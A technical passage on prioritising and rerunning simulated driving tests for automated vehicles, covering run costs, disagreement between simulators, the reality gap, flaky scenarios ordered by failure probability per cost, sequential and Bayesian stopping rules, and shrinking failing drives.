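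Even for a developer who wants to see every cause, the urgency of a fault depends partly on how often it causes failures. The severity weights in APFDc can reflect this. The tester counts each cause once, at the first test that reveals it, and weights it by the number of failing tests it explains. In the example with 200 tests, the bend gets a weight of 45 and each other cause a weight of 1. Order X then scores 0.938, and order Y scores between 0.974 and 0.996, depending on when it reaches the bend.

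These weights also make the score less sensitive to uncertain grouping. Suppose the grouping method splits the bend failures into groups of 25 and 20, and order X reveals them with its first and second tests. If every group had equal weight, order X's score would rise from 0.500 to 0.570, although the order and the failures are the same. With weights based on the number of failing tests, it would fall only from 0.938 to 0.936.

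## What a run costs and what a cheaper simulator loses

Running the shortest tests first depends on the sixth premise, that the tester knows each test's running time beforehand. So does every method that divides a test's value by its running time. But the running time of a simulated drive depends partly on how the car drives, and sometimes on whether it fails.

### The parts of a run's cost

A run begins with start-up, when the simulator builds the road and the driving software loads its networks. The simulation then advances in small time steps. If the simulator waits for the driver at each step, then

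running time = start-up + (simulated time ÷ time step) × (rendering and physics per step + driver's computation per step)

Suppose start-up takes 10 seconds and the drive lasts 60 simulated seconds, or 1,200 steps of 0.05 seconds each. If rendering and physics take 20 milliseconds per step and the driver takes 30, the run takes 70 seconds. If a new version of the driver has a larger network that needs 60 milliseconds per step, the run would take 106 seconds, even if the new version drove exactly the same way.

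*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) gives only whole-run times, but it gives them for two driving systems in both detailed and simplified simulators, and the difference allows a rough estimate of the parts. The simplified simulators give the driving system the position of everything directly, without camera images or laser readings, and move the car by simple equations. An emergency-braking test of the modular system Autoware Mini took 30 seconds on average in CARLA and 16 in a simplified simulator. A motorway test of FrenetiX, a motion planner, averaged 320 seconds in BeamNG.tech and 80 in a simplified simulator. Rendering, detailed physics and sensor-data processing therefore seem to take up about half of the CARLA run and three quarters of the BeamNG.tech run. These shares are approximate because the averages come from different sets of scenarios and include the time spent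 choosing them.

A longer time step also saves money. Sorokin and colleagues used 0.15 seconds in CARLA, which needs a third as many steps as 0.05 seconds. But a car travelling at 15 metres per second then moves 2.25 metres between commands.

### When an old running time is a good guide

The best evidence for the sixth premise comes from Birchler and colleagues, who repeated the same road tests and found that running times varied by about 1%. The average standard deviation was 1.67 seconds, which would be less than 10% of even an 18-second run. That is small compared with the differences between tests, since the roads ranged from 56 to 3,318 metres.

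The check used the same driver each time, and changing the driver has a much larger effect on run time. BeamNG.AI, at the higher of its two risk settings, averaged 18 seconds per road, while Driver.AI averaged 68 seconds on almost exactly the same roads.

If a new version took 3.8 times as long on every test, sorting by old running times would still give the right order, but only about a quarter as many tests would fit into the night. However, a more cautious driver probably loses most of its time on bends, so running times would increase by a larger factor on winding roads than on straight ones, and the order would change too. A team can correct for this by timing each new version on a small sample of straight and winding roads.

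### When the verdict changes the cost

A crash can end a run early. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) tested PeVi, a system that warns a driver about pedestrians, on a straight road with one pedestrian crossing it. Each run stopped when the car had driven 100 metres, the pedestrian had crossed, or the car had passed the pedestrian. PeVi does not brake, so its warnings had no effect on the length of a run.

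With a system that brakes, the same rules would make the length of a run depend on the verdict. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the pedestrian is 60 metres ahead. If the car fails to brake, the run ends after three seconds. If it stops in time, the run continues until the pedestrian reaches the other side, perhaps ten seconds after the start.

Other failures make a run longer. Two cars that block each other at a junction may stay there until the time limit, so a drive that normally takes one minute could take five.

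If a test fails only sometimes, its average cost depends on its failure probability p:

expected cost = p × (average cost of a failing run) + (1 − p) × (average cost of a passing run)

A test that takes 20 seconds when it fails and 120 when it passes has an expected running time of 100 seconds if its failure probability is 20%. If retraining raises that probability to 60%, the expected running time for the same scenario falls to 60 seconds.

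### How a recorded time can reveal the verdict

This link between running time and verdict can spoil an experiment on test ordering. Researchers usually run every test once, record its verdict and running time, and then give the times to a prioritisation method as known costs. If failing runs end early, those times contain information about the verdicts, which the method is not supposed to have.

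Suppose a suite has ten roads of equal length. Eight drives pass and take 60 seconds each, and two fail after 15 seconds each. Before the tests run, all ten roads have the same expected running time, so ordering them by it does no better than a random order, which has an average APFDc of 0.5. Sorting by the recorded times, shortest first, puts both failures first and gives an APFDc of 0.97.

Timing the tests in a second run doesn't solve this problem. If the same version usually fails on the same roads, the second set of times reveals much the same verdicts. Times from an earlier version are fair to use because a team would have them in practice, but any advantage they give may come from failure history rather than running time. Researchers could also estimate each time from the road's length and the expected speed.

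Birchler and colleagues took their costs from past runs and do not describe removing the verdict's effect on them. Their drivers had no earlier versions, so the past runs probably had nearly the same outcomes as the runs they scored. The costs may have revealed little about the verdicts, because a lane departure did not have to end the run. A simple check would be to compare a test order based on recorded times with one based on road length. If the order based on times finds far more failures, the times probably reveal verdicts.

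### Running tests on several machines

Running tests on parallel machines makes their order less important. The table uses the four tests from the scoring example, in which A takes 60 seconds, B 120, C 30 and D 240. Each machine starts the next test in the order as soon as it is free, and a fault counts as found when the test that reveals it finishes.

| Order | Average time to find a fault, one machine | Average time to find a fault, two machines | Whole suite finished, two machines |
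|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, D, B | 150 s | 120 s | 270 s |
| D, A, C, B | 270 s | 130 s | 240 s |
| C, A, B, D (cheapest first) | 190 s | 130 s | 300 s |

With one machine, starting with D delays the detection of every fault. With two machines, the second can run A and C while the first runs D, so the gap between the first two orders shrinks from 120 seconds to 10. With four machines, all the tests start at once and the order makes no difference.

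A team that needs the full suite can finish sooner by starting long tests early. Running the shortest tests first leaves D until last, so one machine sits idle while the other finishes D.

Adding machines finishes a test suite sooner but doesn't reduce the machine-hours it takes. If the budget is money for renting machines, a team with ten machines can afford no more tests than a team with one, and it may have ten unfinished tests when the money runs out. Test order still matters a great deal for a suite that takes thousands of machine-hours, because even a hundred machines can run only a small part of it at once.

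### The same test in two simulators

Switching to a cheaper simulator also makes room for more tests, but it may change the verdicts. Borg and colleagues compared PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, two commercial simulators made for the car industry. Their results show how much verdicts can differ between simulators even when neither is a cheaper substitute for the other.

The researchers simplified the scene to a straight road, one car and one pedestrian. In each simulator, they ran 40 searches for dangerous encounters by varying the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed. This gave 400 scenarios per simulator. A scenario counted as a safety violation if PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian and the car collided, or nearly collided, with them.

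They then ran each set of scenarios in the other simulator. Of the 229 violations found in PreScan, only 78 (34%) recurred in Pro-SiVIC. Of the 236 found in Pro-SiVIC, 212 (90%) recurred in PreScan. In 106 of the 151 PreScan violations that did not recur, the car and the pedestrian no longer came dangerously close. In the other 45, they still did, but PeVi detected the pedestrian.

Some loss was likely, because a search run in one simulator favours scenarios that depend on that simulator's peculiarities. Still, both simulators used the same starting positions and speeds, and PeVi could not steer or brake. If the system under test were driving, small differences in sensor readings would also change the car's path.

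### Looking for failures that simulators share

A failure that occurs in several simulators is less likely to be caused by a defect in one of them. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) presents MultiSim, a search tool based on this idea. It runs every candidate road in two simulators and favours roads on which the car strays far from its lane in both, by similar distances.

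The drivers were three lane-keeping neural networks, each trained on images from all three simulators in the study. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the car stayed in its lane in the Udacity simulator but left it in both BeamNG and Donkey, a simulator for small model cars. The researchers checked a selection of MultiSim's failures by running each one five times in the simulator that the search had not used. On average, 70% failed every time, compared with 47% of the failures from searches that used only one simulator. That comparison favours MultiSim, because its failures had to recur in only one other simulator, while the others had to recur in two. MultiSim also needs at least two runs per test.

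Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, tested whether two simulators could predict the results of a third. They grouped similar roads and multiplied each group's failure rate in BeamNG by its failure rate in Udacity. They then compared the products with results from the Donkey simulator, which models a real one-sixteenth-scale car. The products matched those results better than either simulator alone in four of six cases. In the clearest case, their correlation with the Donkey results was 0.71, against 0.65 for BeamNG and 0.58 for Udacity.

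Multiplying the two simulators' failure rates reduces false alarms but can hide failures. If the driving system fails on 80% of a group of roads in one simulator and on none of them in the other, the product is zero. A developer deciding which failures to investigate first may accept that, but a team checking whether retraining has broken something should still look at those roads.

### SimFusion: choosing a simulator for each test

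SimFusion, the method that Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues propose, uses a cheap simulator when it is likely to give the same verdict as a detailed one. The method has six steps:

1. Run a sample of scenarios in both simulators and record whether the verdicts agree.
2. Train a classifier to predict agreement from the scenario's settings, such as the speeds of the car and the pedestrian.
3. Use a genetic algorithm to generate new scenarios.
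4. Run a scenario in the cheap simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 80%, and in the detailed one otherwise.
5. Use the results to generate more dangerous scenarios, and repeat until time runs out.
6. Rerun the failures from the cheap simulator in the detailed one to confirm them.

The classifier sees only settings that the tester knows in advance, so running times cannot leak verdicts to it.

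The table gives averages over six searches. In each row, all methods had the same search time, which does not include confirming failures.

| Scenario | Cheap simulator only | Detailed simulator only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 16 s per test, 17 failures | 30 s, 76 failures | 27 s, 247 failures |
| Another car cuts in | 15 s, 0 failures | 28 s, 129 failures | 30 s, 177 failures |
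| Motorway traffic | 80 s, 6 failures | 320 s, 16 failures | 184 s, 44 failures |

SimFusion made 31% fewer runs in the detailed simulator than the searches that used only that simulator, and it found about twice as many failures. In the cut-in scenario, it ran more than a quarter of the tests in the less detailed simulator but saved no time per test. The time spent switching between simulators may have offset the time saved.

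Most of SimFusion's gain seems to come from mixing the two simulators, so its predictions contributed less than these totals suggest. SimFusion found only 17% more failures than choosing the simulator at random for each test with Autoware Mini, and 22% more with FrenetiX. On that basis, random choice would have found about 36 failures per search in motorway traffic, still more than twice as many as the detailed simulator alone.

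The main loss from using a cheaper simulator is missed failures. When the researchers reran a sample of the tests that had passed in the cheaper simulator, 20% of the emergency-braking tests and 16% of the motorway tests failed in the detailed one. Over the six emergency-braking searches, SimFusion found 1,481 failures and ran 1,011 tests in the cheaper simulator. If the sample was representative, it missed up to about 200 more failures.

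Such losses matter less in a search for new failures than in regression testing, where a missed failure may be the one the latest change caused. A team could instead run its whole suite in the cheap simulator first and use the results to order the detailed runs. Suppose a cheap run costs a quarter as much as a detailed one, and the budget covers detailed runs of half the suite. The cheap runs would use half the budget, leaving enough for detailed runs of only a quarter of the suite. This helps only if that quarter contains more than half of the failures. The cheap simulator's verdicts are unlikely to be good enough for this, because the printed figures, though they conflict on the details, imply that it caught at most about 25% of the failures seen in the detailed simulator. Measurements such as the smallest distance to another car might work better.

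Retraining the perception network can add more time, because the new version may change where the two simulators disagree, and the classifier may then need new training data. Collecting this data took 7.4 hours for emergency braking. Spread over six searches, that raised the average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds. If the team had to collect new data for every version and ran only one search on each, the average would be about 152 seconds, slightly longer than the 142 seconds for CARLA alone.

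An end-to-end network that steers by camera could not use these lightweight simulators, because they produce no images. A lightweight simulator for such a network would still have to render the road, perhaps in less detail, so it would save less.

### From the simulator to the road

Even in the most detailed simulator, a test may give a different result than it would on a real road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of this problem and distinguishes false confidence, when a system passes in simulation but would fail in reality, from false alarms, when it fails only in simulation. Both can distort a test order based on past failures. A scenario that causes a false alarm may run first every night, while one that wrongly passes moves towards the end.

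Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that agreement between simulators doesn't establish agreement with physical results, since the simulators may share the same modelling errors. The comparison with the Donkey simulator has this limitation because the reference was also a simulation. Running a test a thousand times can give a precise failure probability for the simulated drive, but the probability on a real road remains unknown because repetition doesn't remove modelling errors.

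Much of the research measures differences without showing whether they affect a test's verdict. Of the 235 studies, only 61 measured more than one of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes, and only three measured all four. Even measuring all four does not by itself show that, for example, an unrealistic shadow caused a collision by making the car brake late. A more realistic image may not change how the car drives, while a small timing error can change the verdict when the car barely stops in time.

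Some of these causes are easier to find in a modular system, because a team can give the planner real detections instead of simulated ones and see whether its path changes. End-to-end networks may have no boundary between modules where a team could do this, and the review found only eight studies of them, compared with 29 of modular systems. Images that look alike to a person can also produce different responses inside a network, so a realistic appearance is weak evidence that the network will drive the same way.

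After a network is retrained, earlier comparisons with real driving may no longer hold. Suppose the old network recognised lane markings equally well in simulated and real images. The new one might rely more on asphalt texture, which the simulator draws poorly. Its failures in simulation would then be less useful for predicting its failures on real roads, even though the simulator had not changed. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend working out which physical comparisons a change affects and repeating only those. They leave to future work testing how many important disagreements this shortcut misses compared with repeating every comparison.

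## Ordering tests that fail only sometimes

To order flaky scenarios, a team needs each one's failure probability p and the expected cost c of running it once, averaged over passing and failing runs. The team can then work out which scenario to run first, and when rerunning a scenario is worth more than trying a new one.

### Failure probability divided by cost

Suppose a team wants to see a failure as soon as possible and runs each scenario at most once. The expected cost up to the first failure, or to the end of the suite if nothing fails, is

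c₁ + (1 − p₁)c₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)c₃ + …

The team always runs the first scenario, runs the second only if the first passes, and so on. The sum is smallest when the scenarios run in order of p/c, highest first.

To prove this, take two neighbours in an order, i and j, and swap them. The cost of earlier scenarios stays the same. So does the expected cost of later ones, because the team reaches them only if both i and j pass, which is equally likely either way. That leaves the cost of the pair:

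- i before j: cᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)cⱼ
- j before i: cⱼ + (1 − pⱼ)cᵢ

Running test i before test j has a lower expected cost if pᵢcⱼ > pⱼcᵢ, which is the same as pᵢ/cᵢ > pⱼ/cⱼ. Any order that isn't sorted by decreasing p/c has at least one pair of adjacent tests that violates this condition, and swapping them lowers the expected cost. Repeated swaps therefore lead to the sorted order.

| Scenario | p | c | Expected failures per hour (p/c) |
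|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 60 s | 54 |
| B | 0.2 | 30 s | 24 |
| C | 0.05 | 20 s | 9 |

The order A, B, C takes 64.6 seconds on average to reach its first failure or the end of the suite. Running the shortest tests first, in the order C, B, A, averages 94.1 seconds. That rule is right only when every scenario is equally likely to fail, and ranking by predicted failure alone is right only when every scenario takes the same time to run.

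### When to run the same scenario again

Now let the team run scenarios more than once, and count how many different scenarios fail at least once. If a plan already contains r runs of a scenario, one more run reveals something new only if the first r all pass and the extra one fails. Per unit of cost, the extra run therefore adds

p(1 − p)ʳ / c

The next table gives this value, again per hour of simulation, for successive runs of the three scenarios.

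| Run | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 54 | 24 | 9 |
| 2nd | 5.4 | 19.2 | 8.6 |
| 3rd | 0.5 | 15.4 | 8.1 |
| 4th | 0.1 | 12.3 | 7.7 |
| 5th | less than 0.1 | 9.8 | 7.3 |
| 6th | less than 0.1 | 7.9 | 7.0 |

The team picks the highest remaining value each time, so it runs A once and B five times before it runs C. A second run of A would add little because the first almost certainly fails. B usually passes, so it is worth running several more times.

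This plan takes 210 seconds and finds 0.9 + (1 − 0.8⁵) = 1.57 failing scenarios on average. If the team instead cycles through the suite, it completes A, B, C, A, B in 200 seconds and finds 0.99 + 0.36 + 0.05 = 1.40. The remaining ten seconds are too short for another run of C.

A team that looks at each verdict before choosing the next run can do better still. Once B has failed, the team can stop running it and move on to C. If B has passed three times, its next run still has a 20% chance of failing, because p is known and the runs are independent. The team should therefore run A until it fails, then B until it fails, then C. In 210 seconds, this strategy finds about 1.75 failing scenarios on average.

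### Unknown probabilities and linked runs

Both calculations assume that the team knows p and that runs are independent. In practice, the team has to estimate p from a handful of runs, many of them on an older version. Even twenty passes in a row don't show that p is close to zero, because a scenario with a failure probability of 14% would produce them about one time in twenty.

Repeated runs of a test may also not be independent. *Systemic flakiness* (Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues, 2025) found that flaky tests in ordinary software often fail in clusters that share a root cause. An overloaded simulation computer could similarly make several drives fail together. In the extreme case, if the load on one night determined the outcome of all five runs of B, they would all pass or all fail. The five runs would then find a failure 20% of the time, not 67%, and four of them would be wasted. Spreading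 the runs over several nights or machines reduces this risk.

Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, distinguishes two kinds of flaky test. Tests that are flaky through non-determinism have independent outcomes with a constant probability, and ordinary statistics apply to them. Other tests are flaky through "statefulness", which means that something in the program or its surroundings changes between runs. For these, he recommends restoring the entire machine, including the operating system, to exactly the same state before every run.

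Böhme suggests the turning point test to tell the two apart. A turning point is a value higher than both its neighbours in time, or lower than both. A series of n independent measurements has 2(n − 2)/3 turning points on average. A team could apply the test to the smallest distance to another car in each of 20 successive runs. It should expect about 12 turning points if the runs are independent, and eight or fewer would suggest that the conditions were drifting. Pass and fail verdicts contain too many ties for this test, which is another reason to store the measurements.

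### Finding a failure and detecting a regression

A single failure shows that a car can crash in a scenario, but not that the latest change made a crash more likely.

Running a scenario once on each version barely distinguishes a real rise in its failure probability from chance. Suppose the scenario fails with probability 0.3 on both the old and new versions. The old version then passes and the new one fails 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of the time, which is a negative flip even though the failure probability hasn't changed. If the probability instead rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the same pair of verdicts appears 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of the time.

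Running a test a few more times doesn't help unless the team also sets a sensible threshold for how large a drop in passes counts as a change for the worse. Huo and colleagues could count any drop in the number of passes out of four, because their verdicts did not vary by chance. If verdicts do vary by chance, and both versions fail each run with probability 0.3, the new version will pass fewer of its four runs than the old one 35% of the time.

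The usual formula for the number of runs needed on each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference in either direction when there is none, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The team needs about 60 runs of each version to tell a failure rate of 0.1 from 0.3, and about 200 to tell 0.1 from 0.2. Pylot took 5.6 minutes per run in the experiments of Amini and colleagues, so 60 runs of one scenario take 5.6 hours.

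The team needs fewer runs if it already knows from many stored runs that the old version fails 10% of the time, and only wants to know whether the new one is worse. It can then run the new version 25 times and flag it if six or more runs fail. This will happen 3% of the time if the failure rate is still 10%, and 81% of the time if it has risen to 30%. Osikowicz and colleagues mention such probabilistic checks as one way to deal with randomness that developers build into a simulator on purpose.

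The team can also check whether the new version is worse across the whole suite. If 1,000 scenarios each have a failure probability of 0.3 in both versions, one run per version gives about 210 new failures and about 210 new passes. The two counts should differ by more than about 40 only 5% of the time. If new failures exceed new passes by more than that, the team has good evidence that the new version is worse overall, after only 1,000 runs of each version. This doesn't show which scenarios got worse, and an improvement in some could hide a regression in others.

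If a team tests 1,000 unchanged scenarios one by one with a 3% false-alarm rate, it would get about 30 false alarms. The team should therefore either require stronger evidence for an alarm or confirm each one with fresh runs.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

A team that has planned 25 runs doesn't always need all of them. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed in the 1940s, checks the evidence after every run and stops when it is strong enough.

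To compare a failure probability of 0.3 with one of 0.1, the team starts with a ratio of 1. After each failure it multiplies the ratio by 0.3/0.1 = 3, because a failure is three times as likely under the higher probability. After each pass it multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The team concludes that the scenario has got worse if the ratio reaches 16, and that it has not if the ratio falls below 0.21. These limits correspond to error rates of about 5% and 20%.

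Three failures in a row give a ratio of 27, which is enough to stop the test. Seven passes in a row are also enough. On average, the test needs roughly 12 to 15 runs if the true failure probability is 0.1 or 0.3, about half of the fixed 25. A scenario whose true probability lies between those values can take longer, so the team should also set a maximum number of runs.

If a team reruns a scenario until an ordinary significance test at the 5% level shows a difference, its false-alarm rate rises well above 5%, because each check is another chance of a false alarm.

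Amini and colleagues tried a different stopping rule on driving tests. They wanted to find the most dangerous outcome of each test, such as the smallest distance to another car, without running every test ten times. After one run, a classifier predicts whether the test is flaky. If so, the program runs it again, and a second classifier uses the largest difference between the runs so far to decide whether to continue, up to ten runs. They compared this with a simple rule that always runs a test twice and continues while the largest difference exceeds a threshold. The table gives the number of simulations for 1,000 tests.

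| Rule | CARLA autopilot | Pylot | BeamNG.AI in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten runs of every test | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Two runs, then a threshold | 5,323 | 7,391 | 4,153 |
| Classifiers | 4,420 | 3,631 | 4,396 |

Both stopping rules found worse outcomes than single runs, though not quite as bad as those found with ten runs. The classifiers clearly helped for Pylot, but the simple threshold needed fewer runs for BeamNG.AI. These counts exclude the 10,000 training runs for each set-up (ten runs of each of 1,000 tests). The classifiers saved only 6,369 runs for Pylot, so a team would have to reuse them several times to save runs overall. If retraining the driver made the classifiers unreliable, the simple threshold would be the better choice.

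### Learning the probabilities while testing

A Bayesian method starts with a provisional estimate of each failure probability and updates it after every run. The simplest version treats the starting estimate as a small number of imaginary runs. Suppose the old network failed 6 of 20 runs of a scenario. Because retraining may have changed the network's behaviour, the team gives this record the weight of only five runs: 1.5 failures and 3.5 passes. The estimate is then

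p = (1.5 + new failures) / (5 + new runs)

The estimate of p, the probability that a scenario fails on a given run, starts at 0.30 and falls to 0.25 after one pass and 0.21 after two. The team can divide this estimate by the cost of a run and choose the scenario with the highest ratio. Scenarios that keep passing move down the order, because each pass is evidence that p is lower than the team thought.

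If the scenario with the highest estimate is always chosen, one that passes a few times by chance may never run again, even if its true probability of failure is high. The same problem arises in the multi-armed bandit problem from statistics, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. The gambler wants to play the machine that seems best, but also needs to try the others to find out whether they are better.

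Thompson sampling is a standard solution. For each scenario, the program draws a random value of the failure probability p from the range that is plausible given that scenario's results so far, then divides it by the scenario's cost. It runs the scenario with the highest ratio. A scenario with few runs has a wide range, so it sometimes gets a high draw and is run again. After many runs, the range is narrow and the draws stay close to the estimate of p.

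An ordinary bandit program maximises the total number of failures, so it would soon run only scenario A for the rest of the night. For test ordering, the reward should count only the first failure of each scenario, or the first from each cause if the team can group failures that way. A program for detecting regressions should instead favour the runs that would most reduce the team's uncertainty about whether p has changed.

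### Assuming that all tests are flaky

Failure probabilities are useful for ordinary software as well. In 2018 Mark Harman and Peter O'Hearn, drawing on their experience at Facebook, proposed that researchers assume All Tests Are Flaky (ATAF). Researchers would design methods that allow for any test's result to change from one run to the next, instead of trying to sort tests into reliable and flaky ones.

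*Deploying Search Based Software Engineering with Sapienz at Facebook* (Alshahwan, Gao and colleagues, 2018), which Harman co-wrote, repeats the proposal and describes a system that partly follows it. Sapienz generates sequences of taps and other inputs that make a phone app crash, then reruns each sequence to measure how reliably the crash recurs. If a developer has just submitted the change responsible, a single crash usually prompts a repair, since it proves that the app can crash. Developers are unlikely to spend time on an older problem that Sapienz can't trace to a recent change if the crash seldom recurs.

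Böhme approached the proposal statistically. His broader aim is to estimate how much testing has yet to reveal, with methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. He estimates the chance that the next random test will reveal a new kind of behaviour by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of random tests run so far. For example, if 500 randomly chosen drives include five types of failure that each occurred once, the estimated chance that the next drive shows a new type of failure is about 1%. The estimate doesn't work for a prioritised order, because the drives are then no longer a random sample.

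The most developed application is the flakiness score in Facebook's *Probabilistic Flakiness* (2020), which starts from the same assumption. Each test has two unknown numbers. One is the probability b that the code or an outside service is in a bad state, so that the test is bound to fail. The other is the probability f that the test fails although everything is in order, and f is the flakiness score. If the system retries a failed test once, there are three possible results:

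| Result | Probability | With b = 0.05 and f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass at once | (1 − b)(1 − f) | 85.5% |
| Fail, then pass | (1 − b) × f × (1 − f) | 8.6% |
| Fail twice | b + (1 − b) × f² | 6.0% |

In this example, 84% of double failures come from a real problem. A statistical program estimates the values of b and f that would best explain a test's recent results, along with the uncertainty in those values. It needs no extra runs, since it uses results from normal testing, and takes a fraction of a second per test. In some of Facebook's frameworks for testing whole applications, improving individual tests could not reduce flakiness below about 10%.

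A driving team could use the same arithmetic but should interpret the results differently. Facebook's engineers treat a pass as proof that a regression is absent and a failure as a reason to rerun the test. If a retry passes, they count the failure as noise. A car that hits a cyclist in one run and avoids the cyclist on the retry may have a serious fault, so the pass proves very little. Facebook also stops running tests that become too flaky on new changes. For driving, that policy could remove some of the most useful scenarios, those where the car only just copes. Alshahwan and colleagues' view that one crash proves a crash is possible suits driving better, provided someone checks that the simulation was physically plausible.

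### Shrinking a failing drive

A team can also make a failure easier to work with by shortening the test. Delta debugging, a technique from ordinary software, repeatedly removes part of a failing input and keeps the shorter version if it still fails. If a flaky test happens to pass after a removal, delta debugging could restore a part that has nothing to do with the failure.

Valle and colleagues adapted the technique in 2026. One of their systems is a small rover that steers by camera with a neural network, and their worked example shows the procedure:

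1. The rover follows a circuit marked by 20 points and leaves it at point 17, so the program discards everything after that.
2. The program starts the rover at point 9, halfway along what remains. The failure still occurs.
3. It halves the rest again and starts at point 13. The failure still occurs.
4. It starts at point 15. The failure disappears, so the program goes back and settles on point 14.

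The program runs the shortened test 30 times to decide whether "the failure still occurs". Because one test can fail in several ways, it first groups the original test's failures and picks the most common group. It accepts the shortened test if that kind of failure occurs at least about as often as before and its measurements don't differ significantly from the original's. For instance, if the original test failed this way in 15 of 30 runs, the shortened test must do so in at least 12. The comparison of measurements is weak when failures are rare, because a significant difference is hard to detect from only a few failures.

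Running each shortened test 30 times is slow, so a quicker version of the method usually runs it only once. If the original failure appears, the method provisionally accepts the shortened test and does the full 30-run check later. If that check fails, it goes back to an earlier version of the test. The quicker method was significantly faster on 6 of the 14 test inputs. On two of the three rover circuits, the median shortened test reproduced the original failure every time, and on the third it did so in more than 80% of runs.

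Shrinking a test can raise its p/c by making it both more likely to fail and quicker to run. Suppose a drive takes 120 seconds and fails 20% of the time, while its shortened version takes 30 seconds and fails half the time. The shortened version's p/c is ten times as high. It also makes a repair much quicker to check. The long drive would have to pass 14 times in a row, which takes 28 minutes, before the chance of such a run with the fault still present fell below 5%. The short one would need five passes, which take two and a half minutes.

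When a test is shortened to start from rest just before a sharp bend, the car will probably get round it safely, so the simulator has to restore the car's speed as well as its position, and perhaps the recent images that the network has stored. The team should also keep the original drive, because the shortened one can't be used to measure how often the car would fail on the whole route.

A single 30-run check with Pylot would take 2.8 hours at 5.6 minutes per run. Shrinking is therefore worth the time for a few important failures that developers will study and retest, but too slow for every failure in a nightly suite.

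### Scoring an order over repeated runs

If verdicts vary, a tester could sample many possible rounds, calculate APFDc for each and average the scores. But the ordinary formula can give a higher score to a round that misses a fault, as with tests A to D in the scoring example.

The remedy is to keep the number of faults fixed and give a value of zero to any fault that doesn't appear. The order C, A, D, B still scores 0.789 when D reveals fault 3, but it now scores (390 + 435 + 0)/1,350 = 0.611 when D doesn't. If D reveals the fault half the time, the expected score is 0.700.

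When each test has its own fault and runs once, the expected score is

(p₁R₁ + p₂R₂ + … + pₙRₙ) / (n × t_total)

where Rᵢ is the cost still unspent halfway through test i. The p/c order maximises this score too. Moving i ahead of its neighbour j raises Rᵢ by cⱼ and lowers Rⱼ by cᵢ, so it helps if pᵢcⱼ > pⱼcᵢ, the same condition as before. This version of the rule doesn't even need the tests to be independent. With reruns, the tester would record the cost left at a scenario's first failure, and zero if it never fails within the budget. A report should give the spread between rounds as well as the average, since a team tests in one round at a time.

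Most comparisons of prioritisation methods use labels from a single run of each test, which distorts the comparisons in several ways. For example, if 10 of 100 equally long scenarios fail 90% of the time, 40 fail 20% of the time and 50 never fail, running each once produces about 17 failures. Putting all of those failures first gives an APFD of about 0.915, but ordering the scenarios by their true failure probabilities gives only about 0.83. The difference is due to chance, and no method can eliminate it without using the results of that run.

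A method whose inputs leak the labels, for example through recorded running times, could score higher than one that uses the true failure probabilities, although it would do worse the following night. Chance can also determine which of two methods without such leaks scores higher when they perform similarly.

A fairer comparison would run every test several times, score both methods on each set of verdicts, and report how often each method does better. The methods' inputs must come from runs separate from those used for scoring. Removing flaky tests beforehand is a common precaution that makes the scores steadier, but it leaves out the scenarios where knowing the failure probability p matters most.

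### Whether reruns are worth their cost

One objection to running tests several times is that prioritisation is meant for teams that don't have time to run every test even once. Amini and colleagues' results partly support this objection. When they ran 1,000 tests in BeamNG traffic ten times each, 669 broke the lane-keeping rule at least once, compared with 240 when they ran each test once. That is 2.8 times as many failing tests for ten times the simulation. If they had spent the same time on 10,000 different random tests, they could have expected about 2,400 failures. A team that only wants to find failures, and can generate unlimited new scenarios, should usually run new tests instead of repeating old ones.

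A regression suite is different because it contains a limited number of scenarios that the team has reasons to keep. Ranking its runs by p(1 − p)ʳ/c already takes the objection into account, since a rerun comes first only if no first run has a higher value. Reruns can also be spread over several nights. If a team retrains its network weekly and tests nightly, a scenario that runs every night gets seven verdicts per version without any extra runs.

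A team can also rerun only the scenarios that newly fail. If 50 of 1,000 scenarios newly fail, rerunning each of them ten times takes 500 runs instead of 10,000. This guards well against false alarms but not against missed regressions. A scenario whose failure probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.3 still passes its first run 70% of the time, so the team wouldn't rerun it that night. Over seven nights, the chance that it never fails drops to 8%.

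Robinson's *Better Flaky Failure Analysis* describes how Microsoft's Office team judges whether a failure is new by combining only one rerun with a stored record of typical failures and a statistical model of rare ones. The share of validation jobs that passed rose from 55% to 80%. The stored record makes the rerun far more informative. If a test has failed 1% of the time in the past, two failures in a row would happen by chance once in 10,000 times, but if it has failed 30% of the time, they would happen 9% of the time.

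The 335 professional developers and testers in *A survey on how test flakiness affects developers* (2022) were more worried about losing trust in test results than about the computing cost of reruns. A driving team might weigh the two differently, because a drive costs much more to repeat than most software tests. Still, an hour of an engineer's time spent investigating a false regression costs more than a few extra simulations, and the engineer may ignore the next alarm.

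The number of reruns needed therefore depends on the suite. In MetaDrive, where results hardly ever varied, one run per scenario is nearly always enough. In CARLA, a team that never repeats a run will regularly mistake random variation for a change in the system's behaviour. If the team has time for only a tenth of the suite each night, it could still use most of that time for first runs in p/c order, and keep reruns for new failures and for the few scenarios where even a small rise in the failure probability would stop a release.
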